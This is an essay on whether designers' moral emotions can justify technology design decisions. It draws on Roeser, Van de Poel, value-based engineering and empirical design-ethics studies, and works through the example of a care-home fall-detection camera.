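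The studies of moral judgement support Roeser less. The patients are more willing than other people to approve of killing someone with their own hands to save several others. But according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such research, they typically respond normally to dilemmas that don't involve serious bodily harm, such as whether to cheat on taxes. So they haven't entirely lost the ability to judge particular cases.

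It is also unclear whether the patients are wrong about the killing. A utilitarian would say that they are right and that emotions distort everyone else's judgement. The experiments show that brain damage can change people's moral judgements, but we need a moral argument to decide which judgements are true. The patients' view of failed attempts to harm someone looks more like a moral error. They judge these attempts less severely than other people do, although most of us think it is very wrong to try to poison a colleague even if the poison doesn't work. But this could be because the patients have trouble understanding what others think and feel.

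Many patients get angry more easily after the damage, so it doesn't simply remove emotions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The patients refuse unfair offers more often than healthy people do. The review *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both this result and the judgements about killing. The patients may also have false memories and difficulty imagining the future. Some are bad at recognising emotions in faces but improve when experimenters tell them to look at the eyes, so part of their problem is attention.

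Some of the evidence fits a different explanation, that the patients know what is right but don't care enough about it. *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (Roskies, 2003) uses such patients to argue that people can have moral beliefs that don't motivate them. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* describes an experiment in which 25 patients could choose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards. When the reward went to someone else, they put in less effort than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. They may still have known that helping others is good.

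People who suffered the damage in early childhood may be the best evidence for Roeser. Schneider and Koenigs report that they approve of worse acts than patients injured as adults do, including plainly selfish violence. Perhaps people need emotions to learn morality but can keep much of what they have learned if their emotions fade. Cases of early damage are very rare, though, and the damage could have disrupted moral learning in some other way.

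### Feelings and probabilities

The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose studies of public risk perception are an important source for Roeser, is more cautious about emotions. He and his colleagues describe an affect heuristic, in which people judge the risks and benefits of something by how much they like or dislike it. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, will tend to think it is both useful and safe, even though useful things are often dangerous. If the engineer dislikes the camera because it degrades residents, he may also overestimate the chance of a leak and underestimate how many falls the camera detects.

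Roeser reports that Slovic wants experts to take the public's emotions seriously because they convey meaning, but that he thinks analytic methods should settle how large a risk is. This view fits dual process theory, a common psychological theory that distinguishes a fast, intuitive and emotional system of thinking from a slow, analytical one that can correct it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further and, according to Roeser, would exclude emotions from decisions about risk. He especially worries about what he calls probability neglect. When people picture something dreadful, they tend to focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Suppose better encryption reduced each resident's yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.01%. The expected number of leaks would drop from 0.4 to 0.004 a year, but the thought of strangers watching a resident undress might be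 just as upsetting as before. A company that followed this feeling might spend money on preventing a very unlikely leak instead of preventing falls.

Roeser replies that moral emotions do not fit well into dual process theory. Sympathy with people far away, for example, can take thought and imagination, and people can give reasons for it. She also thinks that engineers can learn how large a risk is from science and what is morally important about it from emotions. She admits that emotions can be mistaken and can favour what is close by, but points out that reasoning and observation are fallible too. People can correct an emotion with facts, argument or another emotion, as when sympathy makes someone less selfish.

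Dividing the work in this way answers part of Sunstein's objection. The engineer is indignant about design B because nobody asked the residents, which is true however likely a leak is. Probability still matters a little, since hardly anyone thinks a company must ask permission for a one-in-a-billion risk. Fear is more vulnerable to the objection, because how dangerous something is depends largely on how likely it is to cause harm. So a team should probably trust the engineer's indignation about consent more than his fear of a leak.

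It's harder to keep the two questions apart in practice. If Slovic is right, a feeling about what matters will also influence estimates of what is likely, often without the person noticing. The team could get its estimate of leaks from someone who hasn't heard the engineer's objection, but the moral discussion would still have to take that estimate into account.

### Are emotions necessary, or only helpful?

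In her commentary on Roeser's 2018 book about risk and emotion, Hayenhjelm focuses on the claim that moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge. She points out that moral knowledge could mean knowing how to respond to a particular situation, being able to analyse a complicated one, or having a body of moral truths that someone could write down. She thinks the evidence from Damasio's patients clearly supports Roeser's claim for the first kind of knowledge, possibly supports it for the second, and supports it much less for the third.

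She also doubts that emotions work well for most decisions about risk. If you see a baby left in the hot sun, nearly everything that matters morally is in front of you. But a risk involves harm that hasn't happened yet and may affect people nobody can identify. The engineer saw one resident turn to the wall, but nobody has seen the leak that design B might cause. You can respond emotionally only to a description of the situation, and whoever wrote the description has already chosen what to emphasise.

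Hayenhjelm also questions how we could correct a mistaken emotion. You can switch off a red lamp to check whether a wall really is red, but when one person sees an act as cruel and another sees it as just, there may be no similar test. Roeser would have them check their emotions against reason and compassion, but Hayenhjelm asks how we know that compassion gives the right answer if we have no independent standard of right and wrong.

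In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, a reply to critics with the same title as her book, Roeser (2020) says that she has argued throughout for the importance "rather than necessity" of emotions. She says people can reason about ethics in the abstract without feeling anything, but someone who had learned ethics only from a book would probably be bad at judging particular situations. She adds that emotions can respond to distant and complicated situations, and that feeling torn can show that a choice is a real dilemma. The engineer might feel torn between B and C.

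Roeser thinks that there are objective moral truths and that emotions are fallible attempts to grasp them. This gives a standard for correct emotions, but not a way to check whether an emotion meets it, which was Hayenhjelm's question. Roeser's practical answer is that people should compare points of view and be cautious even when everyone agrees, since agreement may be groupthink. Hayenhjelm had argued that one very competent person could in theory provide all the moral insight a decision needs. Roeser agrees, but thinks that in practice everyone needs others to point out what they have missed.

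Roeser's claims haven't been quite as modest as she says. In *Emotional Engineers* she called emotions a "necessary source of moral reflection about risky technologies". Even in her reply, she says that empirical observation and logic can't replace emotional sensitivity. The most plausible way to reconcile these statements is that a person can make a particular moral judgement without an emotion, but couldn't fully understand morality without ever having had one. A colleague without emotions could then use the list of criteria to reject design B, but people needed emotions to draw up a good list. Hayenhjelm considers a similar view, on which emotions are necessary for forming moral principles and much less important afterwards. She thinks that Roeser can't accept it, because Roeser doesn't believe that principles can guide moral judgement to that extent.

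Design teams don't need to settle whether emotions are necessary for judging a technology or only helpful. If they are only helpful, that is still enough reason to ask the engineer what he felt and to investigate it. Only the stronger claim, that emotions are necessary, would imply that a team that felt nothing about the camera couldn't judge it properly.

The philosopher Steffen Steinert asked Roeser how people can cultivate their emotions. *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* answers that they can pay attention to their metaemotions (emotions about their emotions), discuss their emotions with others, and engage with art about risky technologies. Roeser accepts Steinert's point that art needs the right setting, since it can also mislead and manipulate people.

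### Value-based engineering and Scheler

The information-systems researcher Sarah Spiekermann has developed a more detailed design method called value-based engineering. It draws partly on the German philosopher Max Scheler, who thought that values exist independently of what anyone prefers and that people become aware of them by feeling them. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes this feeling as an attraction to positive values and a repulsion from negative ones. It gives the example of a chief executive who thinks that privacy is outdated. On Scheler's view, privacy is valuable whatever the executive thinks, and his customers may still feel its value. Scheler's account resembles Müller's idea of value feelings.

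Spiekermann and Winkler adapt several of Scheler's terms for engineers. A *core value*, such as security, appears in *value qualities*, such as confidentiality. Engineers can't build a value into a machine, but they can build in *value dispositions*, such as encryption, which let people experience the value when they use the system. The system is then a *value bearer*. In the care home, privacy might be the core value, and one of its qualities might be not being watched while undressing. Software that replaces the picture with an avatar would be a disposition.

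They also follow Scheler in ranking a value higher if, for example, it lasts longer, satisfies people more deeply or is worth more in itself. They tested their method with a start-up that offered video consultations with doctors and planned a database in which doctors would recommend specialists. They rank respect between doctors above the database's efficiency because they consider respect good in itself and efficiency good only as a means to something else. But a patient who sees the right specialist sooner may live longer, so it may be more useful to compare respect with health. The ranking also didn't settle the company's main choice. The researchers recommended prioritizing knowledge sharing between doctors, but the chief executive chose equal access for patients.

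In this method, stakeholders answer three questions, one each from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics: what good and bad consequences the system could have, how it could harm people's character, and which of the values they have identified they would want everyone to protect. A fourth question should come from the ethical tradition of the region where the company will use the system. Stakeholders must name the value behind each issue they raise, and a "value expert" then sorts the answers. Although Scheler thought that we feel values, the method doesn't ask people directly what they feel. Their feelings presumably influence their answers, but someone could answer all the questions by reasoning alone.

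The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up a working group in 2016 to write a standard for addressing ethical concerns during design. The result is IEEE 7000, published in 2021. Spiekermann was the group's vice-chair and the main author of its first drafts, so value-based engineering and the standard developed together. But the group replaced Scheler's term "value qualities" with "value demonstrators", which it defined as manifestations of a core value that either serve or undermine it. An engineer can look for these without believing that values exist independently of us or that we know them by feeling.

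The engineer could therefore take part in such a process without mentioning his indignation. He could say, when asked about consequences, that the camera shows residents undressing, and name privacy as the value at stake. If he also mentioned that the resident had turned to the wall and that he had felt ashamed of watching, the value expert might realise that dignity was at stake as well.

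## How does a felt response become a design requirement?

Even if everyone at the company agrees that filming the resident degraded her, the engineers still don't know what to build. They can't test a product for "dignity", so they need something more specific.

Van de Poel proposed a tool for this problem in 2013, the values hierarchy. At the top are values, such as privacy. Below them are norms, which state what it means to respect or pursue a value in a particular context. At the bottom are design requirements, which are specific enough to guide an engineer. The engineer's case has two steps before the hierarchy begins and one after it ends:

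| Step | In the care home | What else the step needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | The engineer feels ashamed and indignant | |
| Judgement | Filming this woman degrades her | Correct facts and no defeater |
| Value | Her privacy was at stake | An account of what made the filming wrong |
| Norm | Nobody should see a resident undressed through the fall detector unless she needs help | A conception of privacy, and a generalisation to other residents |
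| Design requirement | The detector must not produce pictures of the bedroom | Technical facts, and a comparison with other values |
| Product | A floor sensor in place of the camera | Evidence that the sensor works and that the home can afford it |

No row follows logically from the row above it. The right-hand column lists what the team has to add, most of which doesn't come from the engineer's experience.

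### Naming the value

To name the value, the engineer has to work out what he was objecting to. The resident was undressing, a stranger was watching, she couldn't see who it was, and she couldn't make it stop. He can use Deonna and Teroni's test of comparing reactions. If he doesn't mind a nurse helping the same woman undress but would mind a stranger watching her sleep, "privacy" is a better name for the value than "modesty", because nakedness is not the main problem. If he mainly minds that she had no warning, the value may be autonomy, and a light that comes on whenever someone is watching might meet his objection.

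In lecture slides for the KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, Van de Poel tests whether a property of a product is a value by asking whether it gives some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to respond positively to the product. Being safe gives such a reason in the case of a car, but being red probably doesn't. This resembles Kauppinen's idea that values call for a response.

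The hierarchy also works from the bottom up. Someone can start with an existing design requirement and ask what purpose it serves. The engineer could ask why the fall detector needs a picture. Perhaps a nurse has to check whether an alarm is real before she leaves another resident, in which case the picture serves safety. But if the company mainly wants recordings to improve its software, the team shouldn't defend the picture as a safety measure. The same question applies to people on the engineer's side, since a manager who supports the floor sensor "for the residents' dignity" may actually support it because it is cheap.

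### Three conceptions of privacy

People who agree that privacy is at stake may disagree about what privacy is. Van de Poel therefore separates conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which works out what it requires in a particular context. He describes three conceptions of informational privacy and shows that each would lead to a different health app.

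On one conception, privacy is secrecy, so someone has privacy as long as others don't know their personal information. A health app should then collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. In the bedroom, this favours the floor sensor, although even that records how often someone gets up at night.

Others understand privacy as control over what you share, with whom and for what purpose. On this view, the app would need to record each user's choices and let her change them, and the care home could keep the camera but put a switch beside the bed. This also explains why the signed consent form wasn't enough, since the resident had no way to change her mind while she was undressing. But a resident who forgets to turn the camera back on has no fall detector that night, and one with advanced dementia may not be able to choose.

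A third conception, contextual integrity, holds that information should go only where the norms of the situation allow. Most people think it appropriate to share medical data with their doctor but not with their employer. Similarly, a resident might accept being seen undressed by a nurse but not by a software engineer. The home could then keep the camera, send pictures only to the nurse on duty, and have the company test its software on actors.

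The engineer's reactions give some evidence about which conception fits his objection. If he would be just as indignant about a nurse watching, contextual integrity doesn't capture it. If he would stop being indignant on learning that the resident had a switch and had left the camera on, control probably captures it. This evidence is limited because the residents may have other objections, and the team needs reasons for applying one conception to all of them.

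### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

All three conceptions are about information. Reactions to Google Glass, a small computer with a camera worn like glasses, suggest that privacy includes something more. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2018) studied how people put new meanings of privacy into words while discussing the device online. They call this "morality in the making". They did not start from a fixed definition of privacy and count how many people thought Glass violated it.

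Van de Poel draws on their finding that people experienced Glass as an intrusion on their privacy even when the wearer wasn't using it to record. In that case Glass collected no information about them, so none of the three conceptions explains the complaint. Van de Poel concludes that designers of Glass had to consider spatial privacy as well as informational privacy.

The study also addresses a problem named after David Collingridge. When a technology is new, designers can easily change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much money and political support may depend on it that they can hardly change it. Kudina and Verbeek think that technologies help shape the standards by which people judge them, and they propose a "modest and empirically informed" kind of anticipation. Designers can study how values are already shifting as people encounter an early version,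 without guessing what people will value in twenty years.

People who discuss a gadget online are not a random sample of the public, and many of them had probably never met anyone wearing Glass. So the study is better evidence of what privacy can come to mean than of how many people understand it that way. It also doesn't settle whether people had noticed an aspect of privacy that earlier devices seldom threatened, or had started using the word "privacy" for a new dislike. To decide between these, we need a reason why wearing a camera that isn't recording could wrong someone. One plausible reason is that the people in front of it can't tell whether it is recording, so they have to behave as if it were.

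That reason applies to the care home too. Even if the camera itself replaced every picture with an avatar and the company stored nothing, the resident might still turn to the wall each night, because all she can see from her bed is a lens. A team that took this seriously might require that she be able to check for herself that nobody can see her. A shutter over the lens or a floor sensor instead of a camera would meet that requirement, but a better privacy policy would not.

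### From a norm to a requirement

The norm in the table is that nobody should see a resident undressed through the fall detector unless she needs help. It covers people the engineer has never seen, including a man down the corridor who doesn't care who sees him. To justify it, the team needs to know how other residents feel about being seen, and whether the home could offer different devices in different rooms. The exception for people who need help comes from a judgement about how much help matters, which the engineer's indignation doesn't provide either.

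A design requirement has to be more definite than this. Testers can't measure whether a detector meets the requirement "the pictures must be respectful", but they can check "the detector must not produce pictures" or "the detector must show people only as avatars". An avatar would let a nurse see that someone is lying on the floor, but it might hide that the person is bleeding. The team also has to consider feasibility at this point. A floor sensor has to work under a carpet and distinguish a person from a dropped suitcase. If an engineer says that it can't, the team should ask whether such a sensor is impossible to build or only too expensive.

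### 95 falls or 85

Suppose the camera detects 95 of every 100 falls and the floor sensor detects 85. If the forty residents have 60 falls a year in their bedrooms, the camera misses 3 and the sensor misses 9, so choosing the sensor means six more falls a year without an alarm. Some of those residents will get up by themselves or call out, but others may lie on the floor until morning.

If each resident dresses and undresses once a day, the cameras film someone dressing or undressing 29,200 times a year. Nobody will see most of this footage if the nurse gets a picture only when there is an alarm. But bending down to take off a sock looks a bit like falling, which is why the engineer was testing the software. If one occasion in a hundred sets off a false alarm, a nurse will see a half-dressed resident 292 times a year.

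If the team looked only at the detection rates, it would choose the camera. If the engineer's moral judgement is justified, the team has a reason to include the 292 pictures in the comparison and treat them as more than an inconvenience. His experience may also help the team work out what is wrong with the pictures. For example, if he objects to strangers watching but not to nurses, most of the pictures may not matter much.

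But he can't tell from his experience how the two harms compare. If they were all that mattered and the team added them up, the sensor would be better whenever being seen half-dressed is more than about a fiftieth as bad as an undetected fall (6 divided by 292). The engineer may be certain that the filming is degrading and have no idea whether it is a tenth or a thousandth as bad as an undetected fall. He can't work this out from the strength of his indignation, since emotions respond poorly to numbers. He has also seen only one of the two harms. A night nurse who once found a resident on the floor at six in the morning, cold and unable to speak, may feel just as strongly about the six falls. If the team wants to use moral experiences at all, it should ask her as well.

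The engineer could reply that degrading someone should never be weighed against preventing falls, and he may well feel that way in his indignation. But he would presumably accept the pictures if they saved a life every night, so he needs an argument about where the limit is.

Van de Poel lists four strategies for handling conflicts between values. One is adding up the effects on a single scale. Another is satisficing, which means setting a minimum for each value. If the team requires a device to detect 90% of falls and produce no pictures, both devices fail. If it requires only 80% detection, the sensor passes. The outcome depends on the threshold, so the team has to defend the threshold it chooses.

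Respecification means looking for another adequate way to specify one of the values. The team specifies safety as the percentage of falls detected, but much of the harm may come from lying on the floor for a long time. If the norm is that nobody should lie there for more than an hour, the sensor and hourly rounds together might satisfy it. A nurse who opens the door every hour also intrudes, though residents may mind that less.

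The remaining strategy is innovation, which means finding a design that avoids the conflict. A second sensor that caught two thirds of the falls the first one missed would raise the total from 85 to 95 without producing pictures. It would have to detect the kinds of falls the first sensor misses, such as a slow slide off the edge of the bed.

The engineer's experience is probably most useful for respecification and innovation. If he can tell the team that he objects to people watching the resident but not to a machine monitoring her, they know which alternatives to look for. They may then find one that spares them from deciding how many pictures are as bad as one fall.

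### What people value and what is valuable

So far the team has assumed that privacy is morally valuable and not just something people want. Manders-Huits says value sensitive design can't draw that distinction. In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) report a related worry that designers without an explicit ethical theory may end up with an "unprincipled or unbounded" set of values. They conclude that designers need to add such a theory.

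The range of things people call values can be very broad. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some writers on values mention morning tea and a walk in the woods. Few design teams would mistake morning tea for a moral value, but strongly held convictions are harder to judge. A family may sincerely describe as a value their belief that their mother should have no secrets from them, but it doesn't follow that a company should build that belief into a product. Philosophers often call the inference from what people value to what should be built a naturalistic fallacy. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, review work that recommends using ethical theories to avoid it. The criticism is still current in work on technology for older adults, where *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* repeats it as the main limitation of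 value sensitive design.

Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, adds that designers can obscure their own voice and so claim a moral authority they haven't earned. In the care home, a report that "stakeholders value privacy" may conceal that the engineer decided which of their remarks were about privacy. Jacobs also notes that value sensitive design gives no justification for trading one value against another. This seems the more serious problem for the choice between the camera and the sensor, because interviews could show that everyone values both privacy and safety without helping the team decide.

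Hutton's moral empiricism answers part of the criticism. If moral emotions can justify beliefs, then some of what designers learn from stakeholders is evidence about what is right and not only about what people want. But a designer who asks residents "What is important to you?" will get a mix of wants, opinions and moral experiences. To separate them, she would have to ask about particular incidents, find out what each person was responding to, and look for defeaters. Even then, she could easily record Katherine's outrage at two men kissing as a concern for "decency".

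### Should designers adopt an ethical theory?

Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to use a mid-level ethical theory, roughly one more specific than utilitarianism but more general than a code of conduct. Jacobs later chose Martha Nussbaum's theory of capabilities, which lists ten things that every person ought to be able to do or be to live with dignity. In Jacobs's method, these capabilities replace values at the top of the hierarchy, so stakeholders' wishes no longer determine what goes there.

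*Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (Maocheia-Ricci and Law, 2026) suggests that designers could do the same with other philosophies. Its example starts from John Rawls's list of primary goods, which includes freedom of movement, income and the social bases of self-respect. Eva Kittay criticised the list for neglecting people who depend on care and those who look after them. She added the good of being cared for when you are dependent and supported when you care for others. A team that used Kittay's list in the care home would have to consider the night nurse as well as the resident. A detector that gave ten false alarms a night would be bad for both of them. The method is still only a proposal, and the paper describes this application as hypothetical.

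Designers have also worked from religious ethics. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* uses Catholic Social Teaching to identify seven design patterns for social media. It also reports interviews with 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who thought that, overall, the patterns expressed the intended virtues. This shows that designers can turn a moral tradition into fairly specific recommendations, but someone who doubts the tradition would need a different kind of evidence to accept them.

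A theory can rule out some preferences, but it may not settle a trade-off. Nussbaum's list includes both bodily health and the emotions, so the night nurse and the engineer could each appeal to it. Designers also have to choose a theory. Maocheia-Ricci and Law recommend one that matches the community the team is designing for. That is sensible, but a team could easily pick the theory that supports what it already wanted to do. Manders-Huits could then ask whether its choice of theory was a mere preference.

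Van de Poel notes that critics have also made nearly the opposite complaint, that value sensitive design assumes too many universal values. He suggests that both complaints arise because designers must work amid disagreement and moral uncertainty. He thinks that design for values as a whole shouldn't commit to one moral theory in those conditions. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) supports using several because different theories encourage people to look at a technology in different ways.

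Another reason not to give a theory the final word is that moral experiences can sometimes show it is wrong. They can't do this if people use the theory to decide in advance which experiences count. If Fred had been on a design team that accepted only values permitted by his utilitarianism, the team would have dismissed his horror at slavery as a preference. The collective scrutiny that Van de Poel recommends avoids this problem. In earlier work with Sjoerd Zwart, he drew on reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. The engineer's judgement and a principle about consent could then each count against the other.

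### Umbrello on intuitions and bias

Steven Umbrello thinks that designers don't need an objective moral foundation. In *The moral psychology of value sensitive design*, he treats moral intuitions as necessary but insufficient, and proposes correcting them for bias before relying on them. He uses "intuition" to mean a quick judgement whose origins the person can't observe, so the term covers more than moral experiences.

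He gives several reasons for distrust. One comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people usually make a moral judgement first and think of reasons afterwards. When Haidt tells people a story about safe, consensual incest, they feel strongly that it is wrong but have trouble explaining why. Lucius Caviola and colleagues argue that biases can make people irrationally hostile to technologies that improve mental abilities. J. Klein thinks that evolution equipped us to judge other people's behaviour but not complicated machines, whose causes and effects are hard to see.

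If Haidt is right, the reasons the engineer gives for his indignation may have little to do with what caused it, which is a problem for a team that wants to judge his indignation by those reasons. Deonna and Teroni's test is less affected, because the team can show him different recordings and observe when he objects.

Klein recommends imagining the technology as a person. The care home's camera would be someone who stands in the corner of the bedroom all night, says nothing, remembers everything and describes it to the company on request. Hardly anyone would want her there. The exercise is vivid, but it can mislead because, unlike the camera, a person would also form opinions about the resident.

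Umbrello's main example is the Double Reversal Test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed to detect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. They imagine that a poison is about to lower everyone's mental abilities, so people enhance their abilities to compensate. Later the poison wears off. People can now keep the enhancement and be cleverer than before the poison, or reverse it. Someone who first opposed enhancement but wouldn't reverse it now was probably influenced by status quo bias.

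A version of the test for the care home might start with two night nurses leaving, so that staff watch the residents less closely. The home installs cameras to compensate. A year later it hires two new nurses and has to decide whether to remove the cameras. If the engineer would keep them, he may have been objecting to the change more than to the filming. If he would remove them, status quo bias is a less likely explanation for his objection. But the test wouldn't show whether he has some other bias, such as anger at the manager.

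Umbrello doesn't say that such tests make moral judgements certain, and he leaves the question of which tests work best to future research. He also acknowledges that designers are at least as prone to bias as everyone else and would have to use the tests on themselves. A team that has spent two years developing a camera may find it difficult to test its own judgements about it.

Umbrello's argument that intuitions are necessary shows that designers need people's intuitions to learn what those people value, but not that they need them to learn what is right. Correcting for bias may reveal what Umbrello calls people's "authentic" values, but Manders-Huits worried that authentic values can be bad. Katherine, for example, might pass every test for bias and still be outraged by two men kissing. Umbrello replies that values shared between people are enough for practical purposes, and that design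 teams can't wait for philosophers to find a foundation. That is a reasonable defence of using the method now, but the engineer believes that the filming is wrong, not only that most people would object to it once their biases were corrected.

### Testing the finished design

Once the home has installed the floor sensor, a tester can easily confirm that it takes no pictures, but it's harder to tell whether the resident now has the privacy she lacked. Van de Poel says there are currently no good methods for checking whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. He also finds few good examples of projects that addressed several values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated.

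A new project at Delft University of Technology aims to turn moral experiences into design requirements. Van de Poel, Hutton and Desmet won funding for it in the Dutch research council's 2025 round, according to Delft Design for Values' *NWO Funding Awarded for Moral Experiences and Design for Values*. The project centres on "techno-moral experience", meaning how people affected by a technology experience it emotionally and morally. The researchers plan to use this concept to adapt existing methods of design for values, test the adapted methods in real design projects, and produce a toolkit for designers. The project is probably only months old, since VU Amsterdam announced its own awards from the competition on 1 July 2026 in *VU Projects Kick Off in the SSH Open Competition L*. Delft's announcement describes plans and gives no results.

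To show that the toolkit helps, the researchers would have to compare it with the interviews and workshops that designers already use. They could give the same prototype to two teams and have only one ask people about their moral experiences. If that team found more problems, someone would still have to judge which were real, and judging only by how people felt would be circular. The definition also leaves the team to separate moral experiences from annoyance and discomfort. If the resident stops turning to the wall, the researchers will have to find out whether she thinks the new device respects her privacy or she has stopped expecting privacy.

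## What happens when designers work with moral feelings?

Suppose the company that makes the care-home camera teaches its engineers to take their moral feelings seriously. The team might then notice that the camera affects residents' dignity as well as their safety. It might change the product, say by replacing the camera with the floor sensor, and the new product might be morally better. None of these three results guarantees the others, though they are easy to confuse. The team can recognize the problem of dignity and still sell the same camera. Even if it switches to the sensor out of real concern for the residents, six more falls a year may go without an alarm than with the camera.

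Noticing is the easiest of the three to study, because researchers can count the values people write down. To find out whether a product became morally better, they would need to study how people use it and defend a moral judgement about what they found.

### Counting the values that designers notice

Companies often give their engineers a list of values to respect. Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche criticised this approach in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009). According to *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, they argued that designers who start from a list project its values onto the case, and should discover values empirically instead. A list with "privacy" on it would lead the camera team to ask who can see the pictures. To learn what it is like to lie in bed under a camera, the team might have to spend time in the care home. Such fieldwork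 can show what people in a particular place care about, but not which of those concerns are moral.

Bednar and Spiekermann tested another alternative to lists, using questions about consequences, character and duty that are also used in value-based engineering. They first gave 71 master's students in information systems about six hours of teaching on the three ethical theories behind the questions. Then 24 students analysed a smart teddy bear and 12 an app for bike couriers, both invented for the study. The other 35, working mostly in pairs, analysed a real platform for online medical consultations.

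The students came up with 1,471 ideas about good and bad effects. The researchers set aside 207 that concerned emotions or personal characteristics, and sorted the rest into 113 values, 47 of which were virtues:

| Theory | Ideas | Different values | Most common kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | 583 | 78 | Useful for something else, such as efficiency (47%) |
| Virtue ethics | 386 | 79 | Virtues, such as kindness (66%) |
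| Duty ethics | 295 | 74 | Good in themselves, such as equality (57%) |

The students came up with almost twice as many ideas using utilitarianism as they did using duty ethics, but hardly any more values. They always answered the question about duty last, so they may have been running out of ideas. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because duty ethics also produced the fewest ideas in a pilot study where it came second.

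Some of the students' ideas would be hard to get from a company's list, such as the worry that a child who always had a talking bear around might become less courageous. But students also repeated concerns that were already widely discussed. More than half named privacy in answer to the question about duty, whichever product they had. About half of all the ideas concerned the good of individuals, and only about a tenth were purely social.

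The natural environment came up even less. Students mentioned it for the courier app, where bikes might replace cars. Bednar and Spiekermann write that it came up only there, but their appendix shows that six of the 24 students with the teddy bear also named environmental protection.

This study measures what people notice. It had no comparison group that did the task without the theories. The same students had earlier planned the product in a conventional way, but they knew it better the second time, so comparing the two plans would be hard to interpret. The researchers also didn't ask the students how they felt about the products. The results suggest that ethical theories can draw attention to a wide range of values, but leave open whether moral emotions would do this better or worse. The count also treats "convenience" and "dignity" as one value each, and if Katherine had taken part, her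 concern for "decency" would have added one more, for a total of 114.

### A designer redesigns a tap

In *Felt Ethics*, Garrett, Popova and colleagues (2023) describe a way of designing that starts from feelings. They work in soma design, where designers pay close attention to their own bodies and movements. Their example is a two-month project by co-author Thórhildur Ásgeirsdóttir, whom they call Thorie.

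Thorie began by observing how much energy she used at home. She soon became obsessed with using less and felt guilty whenever she fell short of perfection. Eventually the guilt faded, and she became curious about the heat, electricity and water in her kitchen. She then invited two people to workshops about water. One, Eliza, washed her dishes under a thin stream that she directed with her hands. When Thorie tried it with her eyes closed, she opened the tap too far, and Eliza felt uncomfortable and tightened it. This gave Thorie the idea for a tap that opens easily when the local reservoir is full and becomes stiff when the reservoir is low.

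Here we can trace a change in a product to something the designer noticed. But this is a single case, reported by a group that includes the designer, and someone who had read an article about reservoirs might have had the same idea. Garrett and colleagues use the tap to illustrate their theory and don't test whether it saves water. Even if it does save water, a person with arthritis might be unable to fill a kettle during a drought. Garrett and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that designers' own bodies and experiences limit what they notice.

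Thorie's feelings also influenced how strict the design was. She had lived with water shortages in California, where she spent half her life, and she didn't want to distress others by restricting their water use. Garrett and colleagues concede that restrictions might have been warranted. Thorie empathized with people using the tap, whom she could easily imagine, and perhaps less with those who would run short of water if the reservoir ran dry. Her empathy made the design more considerate but may also have made it less effective.

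The article doesn't claim that bodily feelings justify moral judgements. It quotes the philosopher Richard Shusterman, who writes that such sensations "neither explain nor justify our aesthetic judgments" but can improve our aesthetic and even our ethical abilities. Hutton could accept this, since he thinks that emotions, not bodily sensations, justify moral judgements. For a design team, felt ethics is probably best understood as training in what to notice, and the team should then argue for what to build.

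### An ethics toolkit in a city's technical team

*Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) provides more detailed evidence about what designers do with their concerns. It reports a study of a team in the innovation department of a major European city. Sonja Rattay worked there in person for five weeks and attended meetings online before and after. The researchers conducted 13 interviews and observed 30 team meetings and 15 other sessions. The paper uses invented names for the team's five core members.

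The city had developed an ethics toolkit based on a workshop. A team says what its project is for and whom it should help, connects it to the city's values, and scores itself on each value. It then lists risks and decides which to tackle. According to the ethics expert who ran the training, the workshop lets people mention that "something feels off", which they have no chance to do in ordinary meetings.

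A data scientist called Nadine was responsible for making sure that the workshops led to action. She rewrote ideas from them as tasks on the team's backlog, the list from which it planned its work every three weeks. She said that anything of reasonable size that wasn't on the list wouldn't get done. For one project, a route planner for people with mobility impairments, someone in a workshop had suggested designing for an imagined user with more complicated needs. Nadine made this a task and added that a designer should take part, because she worried somebody would forget.

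In another project, the team built software that measured the width of pavements from images, so that wheelchair users would know where they could pass. The team realised only afterwards that the city could also use it to fine people for badly parked bikes, or for flowerpots that weren't in anyone's way. Paul, one of the AI specialists, remembered thinking, "Oh, should we even do this?" The team worked to make others aware of the potential for misuse so that they could prevent it. But it also wanted to be open about its software and perhaps share it, so it was still worried.

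Rattay and colleagues report that the team used the toolkit to push for changes to its projects. Their examples are mostly new tasks, warnings and plans, which show the team acting on values it had noticed, but not a finished product that changed as a result. The researchers weren't trying to evaluate the toolkit, and they didn't measure whether wheelchair users got around more easily. Nadine doubted that a good route planner would be a clear improvement, because if it helped people avoid the bad pavements, other departments might feel less pressure to repair them.

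The researchers worked with two teams but wrote about the one that kept using the toolkit, so we can't learn from their article how often teams stop using it. We also can't conclude that the toolkit caused the team's concerns. Paul, for instance, had always been interested in inclusion and had pushed for accessibility projects.

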